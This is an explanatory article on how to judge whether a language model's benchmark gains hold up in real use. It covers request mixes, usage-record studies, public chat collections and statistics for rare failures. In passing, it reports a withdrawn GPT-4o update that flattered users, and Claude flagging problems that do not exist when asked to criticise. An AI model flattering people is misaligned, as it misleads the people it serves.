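# Do AI model improvements hold up in everyday use? How to measure a model after release

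## What a launch claim says, and what it would mean for it to hold up

Post-release evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model serves the people who use it, rather than how it scored on tests before launch. The models discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, draft documents, write computer code and increasingly operate other software on a person's behalf. The main developers include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They release new versions several times a year and nearly always claim that the new version is better than the old one.

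Developers support that claim mostly with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so a developer can run two models on the same tasks and compare their scores. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. The new model also did the work at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI told customers in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, as a result, "you can get more done within your usage limits".

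The 5.2 points are a measurement, but the claim that customers will get more done is a prediction, because the test does not contain their work. For example, someone pastes in half of a quarrel with a landlord and types "make this nicer", which no test-writer foresaw. From here on, a "request" means everything the model receives in a case like this: the question, the conversation before it and any files that come with it.

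### How a model reaches its users

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of a release. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update flattered people. To make such an update, engineers train an existing model on examples of ideal answers. They then rate answers the model writes itself and adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. They test many small changes separately and combine them in a single candidate.

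The candidate first goes through offline tests, which use stored or written tasks and no live users. OpenAI's offline tests cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company calls them "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Experienced staff also talk to the candidate to catch what the automatic scores miss. Safety tests, some of which can block a launch, cover misuse and sensitive subjects such as suicide. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in a live experiment, or A/B test, and compares the versions on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

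OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, finished on Friday, and spent two days watching early use. On Sunday night it changed the product's hidden instructions to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since committed to treating behaviour problems, such as made-up facts, as reasons to block a launch, and to adding an opt-in trial phase in some cases.

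A major new model reaches users more slowly. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a limited set of organisations would get the model on the first day. Paying subscribers and developers using the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, would get it over the next few days. In companies on the Enterprise plan, it stayed off until an administrator switched it on. According to OpenAI's dated list of releases, GPT-6 began reaching everyone in ChatGPT on 7 October, together with a new interface of visuals and interactive elements. By then the company had also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. Users therefore do not all get the new model on the same day, and many get a new interface in the same week, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the interface caused any change.

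### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network. The system is the product built around it: the hidden instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), the tools such as web search, the memory of earlier chats, the safety filters, the servers, and the software that selects the network's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. Programmers often call this last part the harness. People who use ChatGPT use a system, while most benchmark scores come from a model reached through the API or in a laboratory. The developer may also route a request to one of several variants of the network. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that commercial providers generally do not reveal which exact version produced a given answer in the chat window.

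The same network can behave differently in different systems. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair in April 2025 changed ChatGPT's behaviour through the system prompt alone, before the company replaced the network. Anthropic sells one network under two names. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A biologist may therefore get a full answer from Mythos and a refusal from Fable.

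Companies disclose much of this in the notes to their launch announcements. Under its tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that each score is the best across the available effort settings (how long the model reasons before it answers). It also said that it ran the tests in its research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because its system prompt and tools differ. For two benchmarks, the scores it listed for Anthropic's Fable came from Mythos. On a third, a coding test, it gave Astra an instruction similar to one in Codex, its coding product, which makes the test closer to what Codex users experience.

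Two comparisons on that page illustrate the distinction. On an internal benchmark of safety in computer use, where lower is better, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and Astra scored 2.4%, a gain of 19.6 points. With Auto-review, an extra check that Codex users normally have, the scores were 4.3% and 1.8%, a gain of 2.5 points. Both comparisons are sound, but the second gain is smaller because Auto-review was already protecting users from most of the problems that the better model fixed.

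### The gain in use

What users receive from a new model is an average over everything they ask. If r stands for a kind of request, the gain in use is

G = Σ_r p(r) × [q_new(r) − q_old(r)]

Here p(r) is the share of kind r among all requests the system receives. The shares add up to one, and together they make up the request mix. The letter q stands for the quality of the new or old version's answer, on whatever scale one has chosen. The sum covers all kinds of request, including the long tail of very many kinds that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of use.

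A benchmark score has the same form, with the test-writer's choice of tasks in place of p and the metric in place of q. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly.

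Suppose every request is either precise, meaning it states exactly what the person wants, or vague. The new model scores 10 points higher than the old model on precise requests and 1 point higher on vague ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are precise, the gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 points. Among users who are precise only 10% of the time, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points. Both results are correct, and they differ only because the mix of requests differs.

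If s is the share of precise requests, the gain in this example is 1 + 9s, so it lies between 1 and 10 points. A different mix can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss as long as every kind of request improved. If the new model is instead 2 points worse on vague requests, the gain becomes 12s − 2. The benchmark score still rises by 7.6 points, but the score for the users in the example falls by 0.8. The gain is zero when one request in six is precise. An average can easily hide a regression, which is a change that makes a system worse at something it did well before.

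A launch claim can therefore hold up in part. G may be positive but much smaller than the advertised figure. It may be positive for users as a whole even if programmers gain and poets lose, because people make different mixes of requests. The most demanding reading is that the gain in use is about as large as the benchmark gain and that no common kind of request got worse. A headline number does not show which of these the developer means. G also counts all requests equally, so a better birthday toast counts as much as a correct dose of medicine unless one weights requests by their stakes.

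The right choice of p depends on what the benchmark is for. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise rival benchmarks for choosing fields of work by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a defensible way to track what the strongest models can do, but it sets p to zero for nearly all the tasks that matter to an estate agent.

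### Where a benchmark gain can shrink, vanish or grow

Psychologists call this property ecological validity. As Wang and colleagues use the term, it is the extent to which performance on a test predicts behaviour in real-world settings. A benchmark gain can differ from the gain in everyday use at six points.

The worked example concerns the request mix. Test-writers take tasks from where they are easy to find, and the tasks keep features of their source. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score there does not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Developers also train towards the tests that buyers watch, and public test questions end up in training data, so gains on benchmark-like tasks can be larger than gains elsewhere. Skill at one kind of request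 usually carries over to similar kinds, though how far is an open question. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that a benchmark that did not test your use case carries no information about it. The article later recommends benchmarks for weeding out incapable models, which would be pointless if that were true.

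The wording of a request can change the result even when the user needs the same thing. Benchmark questions are normally complete and grammatical, but a user may leave out a fact that determines the answer, misspell the product's name, or correct the question three messages later. A model that has improved at solving well-posed problems may not have improved at guessing what a user meant by a badly posed one, though its developer may claim progress on both at launch.

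The system around a model can make an improvement look smaller or larger. A safety filter or a poor search tool may hold the new model back, and a good filter may have made the old one look better than it was, as in the Auto-review figures. Limits in the test setup can also inflate a gain. On a benchmark of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI reported 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but explained in a footnote that Sol's score had been lowered by a 300-turn limit that paying customers would not face. Sol had reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Mastykarz raises the possibility that a model with a lower benchmark score does better in a real product because it copes well with long inputs and many tools.

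Scoring replaces the user's q with the benchmark's. An exact-match metric gives full marks to a correct number inside an unreadable explanation. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe that measures such as question-answering accuracy may not match the priorities of the model's users. For a diagnostic tool, they suggest also measuring how often patients have to return to hospital, or what the tool saves. A benchmark also has little room to show improvement once the old model gets nearly everything right, even though users may plainly notice that the new model is better.

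Whether a better answer leads to a better result depends on what the user does with it. Jabbour and colleagues note that some workplaces treat a model's output as one piece of evidence among many, while others treat it as a draft decision that a person confirms or revises. A lawyer who already corrects every draft may end up with the same contract as before and only save time. Another lawyer may find the new drafts good enough to send unread. A small improvement in quality could then save an afternoon, or it could let through an error that a reading would have caught.

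Every term in the formula can change over time. Developers alter the system after launch. For example, OpenAI introduced Astra in Codex with an experimental way of keeping notes during long jobs, which was off at first but which OpenAI planned to make the default within weeks. Customers also switch to newer models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most of the AI traffic measured by the hosting company Vercel ran on models less than two months old. A careful study of one version may therefore appear after many of its users have switched to another.

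The mix of requests also changes, partly because the model improved. Suppose the old model in the worked example scores 80 for quality on precise requests and 60 on vague ones, and the new model scores 90 and 61. With 10% precise requests, average quality rises from 62.0 to 63.9, the gain of 1.9 points. If people come to trust the new model and bring it more half-formed problems, so that precise requests fall to 5%, the new average is 62.45. Anyone comparing the two periods then sees a rise of only 0.45 points, about three quarters less than the original gain, even though both kinds of request got better answers. The observed change is G, the gain at the old mix, plus Σ_r [p_after(r) − p_before(r)] × q_new(r), where the sum is −1.45 in this example.

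Usage records give evidence of the mix of requests people make, and controlled tests can vary the wording, the system and the scoring one at a time. Replay, in which a new model answers recorded real conversations, tests the model on the real mix and wording together. Live experiments compare whole systems on their actual users, whose feedback can be used to check the scoring. Field trials measure what people achieve with the answers, and monitoring after release tracks changes over time.

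## What people ask: the evidence from usage records

How much a model improvement helps in everyday use depends on the mix of requests people make, and the most direct evidence of that mix is providers' records of users' messages. By July 2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. That is too many for staff to read, and the messages include confidential medical, legal and business information. Providers therefore use language models to read them and publish only totals.

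### A million ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI staff and academic economists carried out the study, which the National Bureau of Economic Research also issued. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. No one on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories. The model also received the ten messages before it, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own.

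The largest category was requests for specific facts, at 18.3% of messages. Editing or criticising the user's own text made up 10.6%, tutoring 10.2% and how-to advice 8.5%. Computer programming (4.2%) and mathematical calculation (3.0%), two subjects that OpenAI tests before every launch, together made up about 7%. About two thirds of writing requests were to change text that the user had supplied, which a benchmark based on writing new essays does not test.

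The sample covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes business and education customers, people who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, and all deleted conversations. It also excludes API use, an omission that matters most for programming. Technical help fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. Such work still appears in other records. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding product, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and reported that the average user spent 20 hours a week with it.

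The mix of uses also differs between companies. In an earlier Anthropic study, 33% of work-related Claude conversations were about programming. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Claude's different users and partly to the way Anthropic selected conversations. If two products with such different users adopted the same improved model, their gains in everyday use would differ.

### How Clio groups conversations

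When a list of categories is fixed in advance, any kind of request its makers did not think of ends up under "other". Anthropic built a system called Clio that instead derives its categories from the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*.

Claude first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the embeddings into clusters by placing each one with the nearest cluster centre. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads some examples and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Finally, Claude checks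 the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private details. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad cluster, such as "writing assistance", and work down to a narrow one, such as help with a dark comedy.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a million real conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. The broad categories contained thousands of small clusters. In one, people had Claude run tabletop role-playing games as Dungeon Master, and in another they modeled traffic flow.

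Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let three outside research groups design their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations, as it reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The groups chose the questions but saw only the finished clusters and counts.

### What the privacy step hides

Discarding small clusters protects people's privacy, because a cluster with three members might describe one recognisable family or firm. It also removes the rare requests that make up the long tail.

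*CLIOPATRA* (2026), an analysis of Clio's privacy protections, uses a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster as its example. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a kind of request would have to account for at least one in 5,000 to meet that minimum. On a service with 2.6 billion messages a day, as ChatGPT had in June 2025, one message in 5,000 is more than 500,000 a day. Suppose the sample contained 2,500 different kinds of request with 20 conversations each. Together they would make up a fifth of the sample, but if each kind formed its own cluster, Clio would discard them all under that minimum.

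Many uncommon uses remain in the published data as part of larger clusters. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine distinct activities. The merged conversations still count towards the total, but nobody can tell from the cluster what they were about. Questions about inheriting a farm in Estonia might sit in a cluster called "help with legal documents", and a new model could get worse at answering them without any visible change in the cluster.

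A larger sample would bring rarer requests above the same minimum. Cost is not a major obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues put a run on 100,000 conversations at about $49. But Anthropic said it would raise its minimums substantially after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. OpenAI's study applied a similar rule to its data on users' jobs, and would have put a group of 99 anaesthesiologists into a broader category such as "medical professionals".

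### How long is the tail?

The share of requests that counts as rare depends on how finely one sorts them. Suppose a kind of request is rare if it makes up less than 5% of messages. In Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT data, only two of the seven broad groups are rare, and together they hold about 9% of messages. With the same messages and cut-off but finer categories, 17 kinds are rare and hold about 39%. With Clio's thousands of clusters, almost everything would count as rare, and sorting by exact wording would make most requests unique.

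Clustering adds some randomness. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters and that there is often no single best way to divide a set of conversations. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although the company estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, then using clusters to see what each category contains.

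Sorting requests into finer categories does not change the true gain, G, as long as each q is the average over the real requests in its category. It does change how well a few test tasks can represent a category. How-to advice, for example, is one category in OpenAI's list. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) took how-to tasks from web pages, including glazing nuts in a slow cooker and selling a share in a jointly owned flat. In one answer about the flat, the model left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer. A model can improve at glazing nuts without improving at property law, so a useful category is one within which the gain is roughly constant. Usage records alone can't show where the boundaries of such categories lie, because the boundaries depend on the models.

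### The public collections

Outsiders cannot check the companies' figures against the conversations. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo, 2026), "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Researchers who want to read real conversations mostly use three public collections, each gathered in a peculiar way.

WildChat now contains about 3.2 million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models through a third-party website. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 different models, recorded on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a newer, smaller collection of 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, recovered by searching the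 Internet Archive for links that users had made public.

Chang and colleagues sorted the first two collections by OpenAI's categories and set the results beside the ChatGPT figures. Some of the larger differences, in per cent:

| Kind of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | 18.3 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| How-to advice | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
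| Computer programming | 4.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Writing fiction | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Data analysis | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Asking about the model | 0.4 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

Nearly a third of the conversations in either collection would have to change category for its overall mix to match ChatGPT's. Chang and colleagues attribute the skew to the open public sites where the conversations took place. People go to such sites partly to try out models, which would explain why people ask the model about itself in so many LMSYS conversations.

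A researcher can correct the shares by weighting. Health conversations are about five times as common in ChatGPT as in WildChat, so each WildChat conversation about health would count about five times. Weighting doesn't correct for differences within a category, however. The few people who took a health question to a free demonstration site may have asked different questions from ChatGPT's users.

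Another problem with WildChat is that much of it is templated. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, and found 774 templates that make up 39% of the collection. The most common, with about 200,000 copies, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming chat group. Another, with about 146,000, is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Most of the top ten arrived in bursts after September 2024, evidently from programs using the free site as an API. Anyone who draws a random test set from the full collection, or replays it to forecast how a new model will fail, therefore gets about four in ten requests from templates.

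Requests that software sends to a model are also real use, but chat records mostly miss them. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected 57,640 prompts that programmers had written into public code on GitHub. Among the prompts with an identifiable field of work, there were 77 fields, and the ten most common appeared in 64% of those prompts. The collection counts each prompt once, however often its program runs, so it gives an idea of the variety of these requests but not of how much use each kind accounts for.

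Even without the templates, WildChat's users are unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among WildChat users active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations concerned programming and 21.6% creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among equally light Copilot users. Anthropic, however, describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use. Both descriptions can be true because Copilot's users mostly looked up simple facts, while Claude's users do a lot of coding and office work. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the results by reading the conversations. Because of the mismatch between WildChat and Claude's own traffic, some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories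 on Claude's.

ShareChat's conversations come from several products rather than a single interface or a free demonstration site, and its users were not writing for researchers. Its weakness is that people choose what to share. About 10% of requests in its ChatGPT conversations are for writing, against 28% in OpenAI's sample. Some of that gap may come from the use of a different classifier, which matched human labels 82% of the time, but people probably also rarely share routine tasks such as correcting an email. ShareChat is better suited to comparing products. For example, 63% of requests to Perplexity, a search product, were for information, and Claude had the largest share of requests for technical help, at 17%, though it contributes only 946 conversations.

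### How the mix changes

The mix of requests changes quickly enough to matter between one model and the next. In the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests to create or analyse images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator. People ask for what a system can do, so usage records cannot show what they would ask of a better one.

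A type of use can grow even as its share of messages falls. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, but their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

Studies disagree about whether usage changes because individual people change what they ask or because new people bring different requests. Chatterji and colleagues compared groups of ChatGPT users by sign-up date. Later groups used it less for work, but the share of non-work messages also rose within each group, and the researchers attribute most of the overall shift toward non-work use to that rise within groups.

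Hicke and Tomlinson tracked 11,905 apparently new Copilot users between April and September 2024 and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Over those six months, simple fact look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of all Copilot conversations, while text generation rose from 6% to 12%. This shift came from people who joined later and arrived with different habits, as individual users hardly changed. Heavy users already differed from light ones in their first conversations. If anything, experience seems to have narrowed people's use, since the number of different purposes per person fell by 10 to 30%.

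Both findings can be right. The two studies measured different things over different periods, and someone can keep asking for facts while switching from work to hobbies. Chatterji and colleagues also counted messages, while Hicke and Tomlinson averaged over people. If two people join in the same month and each send ten messages a day, one about work and the other about home, the non-work share for their sign-up group is 50%. If the second person starts sending 30, that share rises to 75%, although neither has changed what they ask about. The rise would appear in a count of messages but not in an average over people.

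This affects how to compare the periods before and after a launch. Following the same people and weighting them equally removes the effects of newcomers and heavier use, but not the effect of people trying new kinds of requests because a new model has come out. A successful launch may encourage people to do this.

### Whether the answers were any good

Usage records are much better evidence of what people ask about than of how good the answers are. A transcript contains the model's answer, but usually not the facts needed to judge it or what the user did next.

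Chatterji and colleagues had a model look for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message, if there was one. Exchanges rated good were about three times as common as those rated bad in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. Better models may have caused the rise, but a change in what people asked may have contributed too. Requests for information and advice score higher than requests to produce something, and they made up a growing share of the total. A user may also thank the model for a wrong answer, or leave without replying after a correct one.

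Task completion is not much easier to judge from the whole conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 WildChat conversations by whether the model had completed the user's task, and they agreed on only 62%. Many of their disagreements were over conversations with no task, such as one in which the user typed "Hi". The model they used as a classifier agreed with one of them on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%.

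Yan and colleagues got better agreement by asking a narrower question, whether an answer dealt with each thing the user wanted. Human judges found their classifier right 87% of the time. It rated 88% of requests to Claude as fully dealt with, compared with 83% for ChatGPT and 67% for Perplexity. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the users of each product asked different things and chose which conversations to publish. The rates also don't measure correctness, since an answer can deal with everything in a request and still be wrong.

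The wording of a question can lead Claude to report problems that don't exist. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will do so even where nothing went wrong, and that it may label a correct answer "overconfidence" for lacking caveats. Clio's accuracy figures apply to topics, and Anthropic advises against citing them for judgements of the model's behaviour. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can open the conversations behind a cluster.

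In one of the outside studies in Anthropic's pilot, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Claude Code conversations from a period that Anthropic had chosen to span the release of a new model. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that with the time the work actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times in an earlier study of developers, but the time without AI is still a guess, and users may have chosen different tasks for the new model.

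## What a sample of requests can show about the rest

Nobody can grade more than a small fraction of the answers a service like ChatGPT gives, so offline tests, replay, live experiments and monitoring all work from samples. Samples give good estimates of averages but often miss anything rare. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every answer is either acceptable or a failure. The gain in use, G, is then the drop in the failure rate when the new model replaces the old one on the same mix of requests.

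### When a sample contains no failures

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random and finds no failures in the answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. After a million, it is three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day on a service with a billion daily requests.

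A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. It would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion requests a day. A tester would need to sample about 30 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI's replay method has the same limit.

Drug companies have long had this problem, since a trial can easily miss a side effect that turns up once the drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise them to assign a frequency to such a side effect using the rule of three, not the number of reports received. This can overstate the frequency, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. Similarly, an AI model that passes a test with no failures could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to just under 3/n, so two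 models that both pass may still differ a great deal.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but their limits are higher because they contain fewer requests. If a sample of 10,000 requests has no failures and includes 50 about medicine doses, the upper limit on the failure rate for medicine-dose requests is about 6%. The rule also assumes that requests are drawn independently. WildChat has many templated conversations, so a sample of 10,000 contains far fewer than 10,000 separate chances to find a failure.

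### Kinds of request that the sample missed

A sample also misses whole kinds of request, but it is enough to estimate what share of the traffic they make up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

The tester sorts the n sampled requests into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. That count divided by n, the Good–Turing estimate, is roughly the share of all requests that belong to kinds not yet seen. If 1,200 of 10,000 sampled requests are each the only one of their kind in the sample, about 12% of new requests will be of an unseen kind. This works because each of those 1,200 requests would be of an unseen kind if the sample held only the other 9,999. Comparing a new request with the full sample is much the same as comparing a sampled request with the other 9,999, so the new request has about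 the same chance of being of an unseen kind.

McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n), a bound restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 5 percentage points, so the unseen share in the example lies between 7% and 17%. With a million requests the margin falls to half a point, which is precise enough for an unseen share of 12% but too wide to be useful for one of 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without some assumption about how the kinds are distributed, no estimator is guaranteed to have a ratio to the true share that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

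The estimate assumes that the requests are independent draws from a mix that stays the same, and that the same rules sort old and new requests into kinds. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, which is a good reason to take only one from each conversation, as Chatterji and colleagues did. The clusters that Anthropic publishes can't be used for this estimate, because the privacy step discards or merges the small ones. That would leave no kinds seen only once, so the estimated unseen share would be zero. A provider would have to count the kinds before that step.

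One example of a kind of request is rarely enough to tell whether a new model handles that kind better. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore ask what share of use falls in kinds with fewer than a minimum number of examples. Good and Turing's reasoning also implies that the share of new requests in kinds with fewer than five examples is about equal to the share of the sample in kinds with five or fewer. Suppose that, besides the 1,200 kinds with one example, the sample has 400 kinds with two, 200 with three, 120 with four and 80 with five. Together these kinds hold 3,480 requests, so about 35% of use falls in kinds with fewer than five examples.

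Pal and colleagues studied wearable motion sensors and hospital records rather than language models, but they also found that the share of use counted as rare depended on how finely they sorted it. In one set of 1,533 sensor recordings, they split 14 activities into 78 categories by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share of use in categories with few examples rose. With a still finer split, about 95% of use fell in categories with fewer than five examples.

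What an unseen share means for a launch claim depends on how different the unseen requests are. If u is that share, then

G = (1 − u) × G_seen + u × G_unseen

With u at 12% and a measured gain of 3 points on the kinds in the sample, the new model would have to be 22 points worse on the unseen kinds to cancel the gain. If the change on unseen kinds is between −10 and +10 points, G is between 1.4 and 3.8. We can therefore establish an average gain while knowing little about the unseen kinds, but we can't claim that no kind of request got worse without testing them.

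Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop. In fuzzing, a program feeds generated inputs to another program to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) shows that, if no error has appeared so far, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that there is still an error the fuzzer could find. That bound does not apply to a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and so may handle a kind of request well once and fail on the next try.

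### Telling two failure rates apart

A comparison of two models needs a larger sample than a check on one, because it has to measure a difference between two uncertain numbers. If the old version's failure rate is p₁ and the new version's is p₂, the number of requests needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up slightly. It corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a new model that removes one failure in five, the formula gives:

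| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 353,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.8 in a million | 353 million |

In every row, the old version fails between 320 and 355 times. The number of requests matters only because it determines how many failures are collected. Bigger improvements are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 requests per version.

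Giving both versions the same requests also reduces the number needed, because only the requests on which they differ help show which version fails less often. Suppose the versions fail on 1% and 0.8% of requests, and both fail on the same 0.5%. They then differ on 0.8% of requests, and about 16,000 requests answered by both are enough to detect the difference, compared with 35,000 for each version in separate samples. Offline tests and replay can pair requests this way, but a live experiment normally can't because each user gets one version.

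A tester can measure rare but important groups more precisely by deciding in advance how many requests to sample from each group, or stratum. Suppose questions about medicine doses are 1% of requests and fail 5% of the time, while everything else fails 0.1% of the time. A plain random sample of 10,000 requests contains about 100 dose questions, and the standard error of their failure rate (the typical size of the error due to sampling) is 2.2 points. If the tester instead samples 2,000 dose questions and 8,000 others, that standard error falls to 0.5 points. The estimate of the overall failure rate also becomes slightly more precise, with a standard error of 0.035 points instead of 0.039.

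The tester must then weight each stratum by its share of real use: 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.149%. Counting failures in the sample without weighting would give 1.08%, about seven times the weighted rate. Someone also has to recognise dose questions before drawing the sample, so stratifying doesn't help with kinds of request that nobody has thought of. Testing many groups separately also produces false alarms. With 24 categories, as in OpenAI's list, and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 71% if the tests are independent. A developer who looks for regressions in every category therefore needs a stricter threshold, which requires more requests.

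### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A request may get an acceptable answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. A test that takes one answer per request will almost always miss the harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability of a bad answer to each request and uses the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen across many more requests.

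They start with one behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and a set of requests that might prompt it. For each request they measure the probability p that an answer shows the behaviour. Drawing many answers measures p directly but is slow. In most of their experiments they instead took a fixed harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

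Next, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the point where the share is 1/n, at ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability. The result is roughly the highest probability to expect among n requests.

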